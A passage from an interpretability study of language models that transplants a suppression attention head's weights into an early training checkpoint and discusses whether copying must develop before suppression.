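The researchers then copied this head's final weights into the checkpoint from step 2,000, changing nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same transplant produced 68% and 41% of the improvement. The head's attention rose along with the ability, and its learned weights were enough to produce a good part of that ability.

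The transplant does not explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once the model copies, or the model may learn copying sooner from the training text. Dahiya and Blondin note that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or training so that copying develops differently. Hapax is one candidate because it removes the reward for copying. If the suppressing head still formed on schedule in a model that hardly copied, the head's development would not depend on copying. A change in its timing would be harder to interpret because Hapax may train the model to suppress copying.
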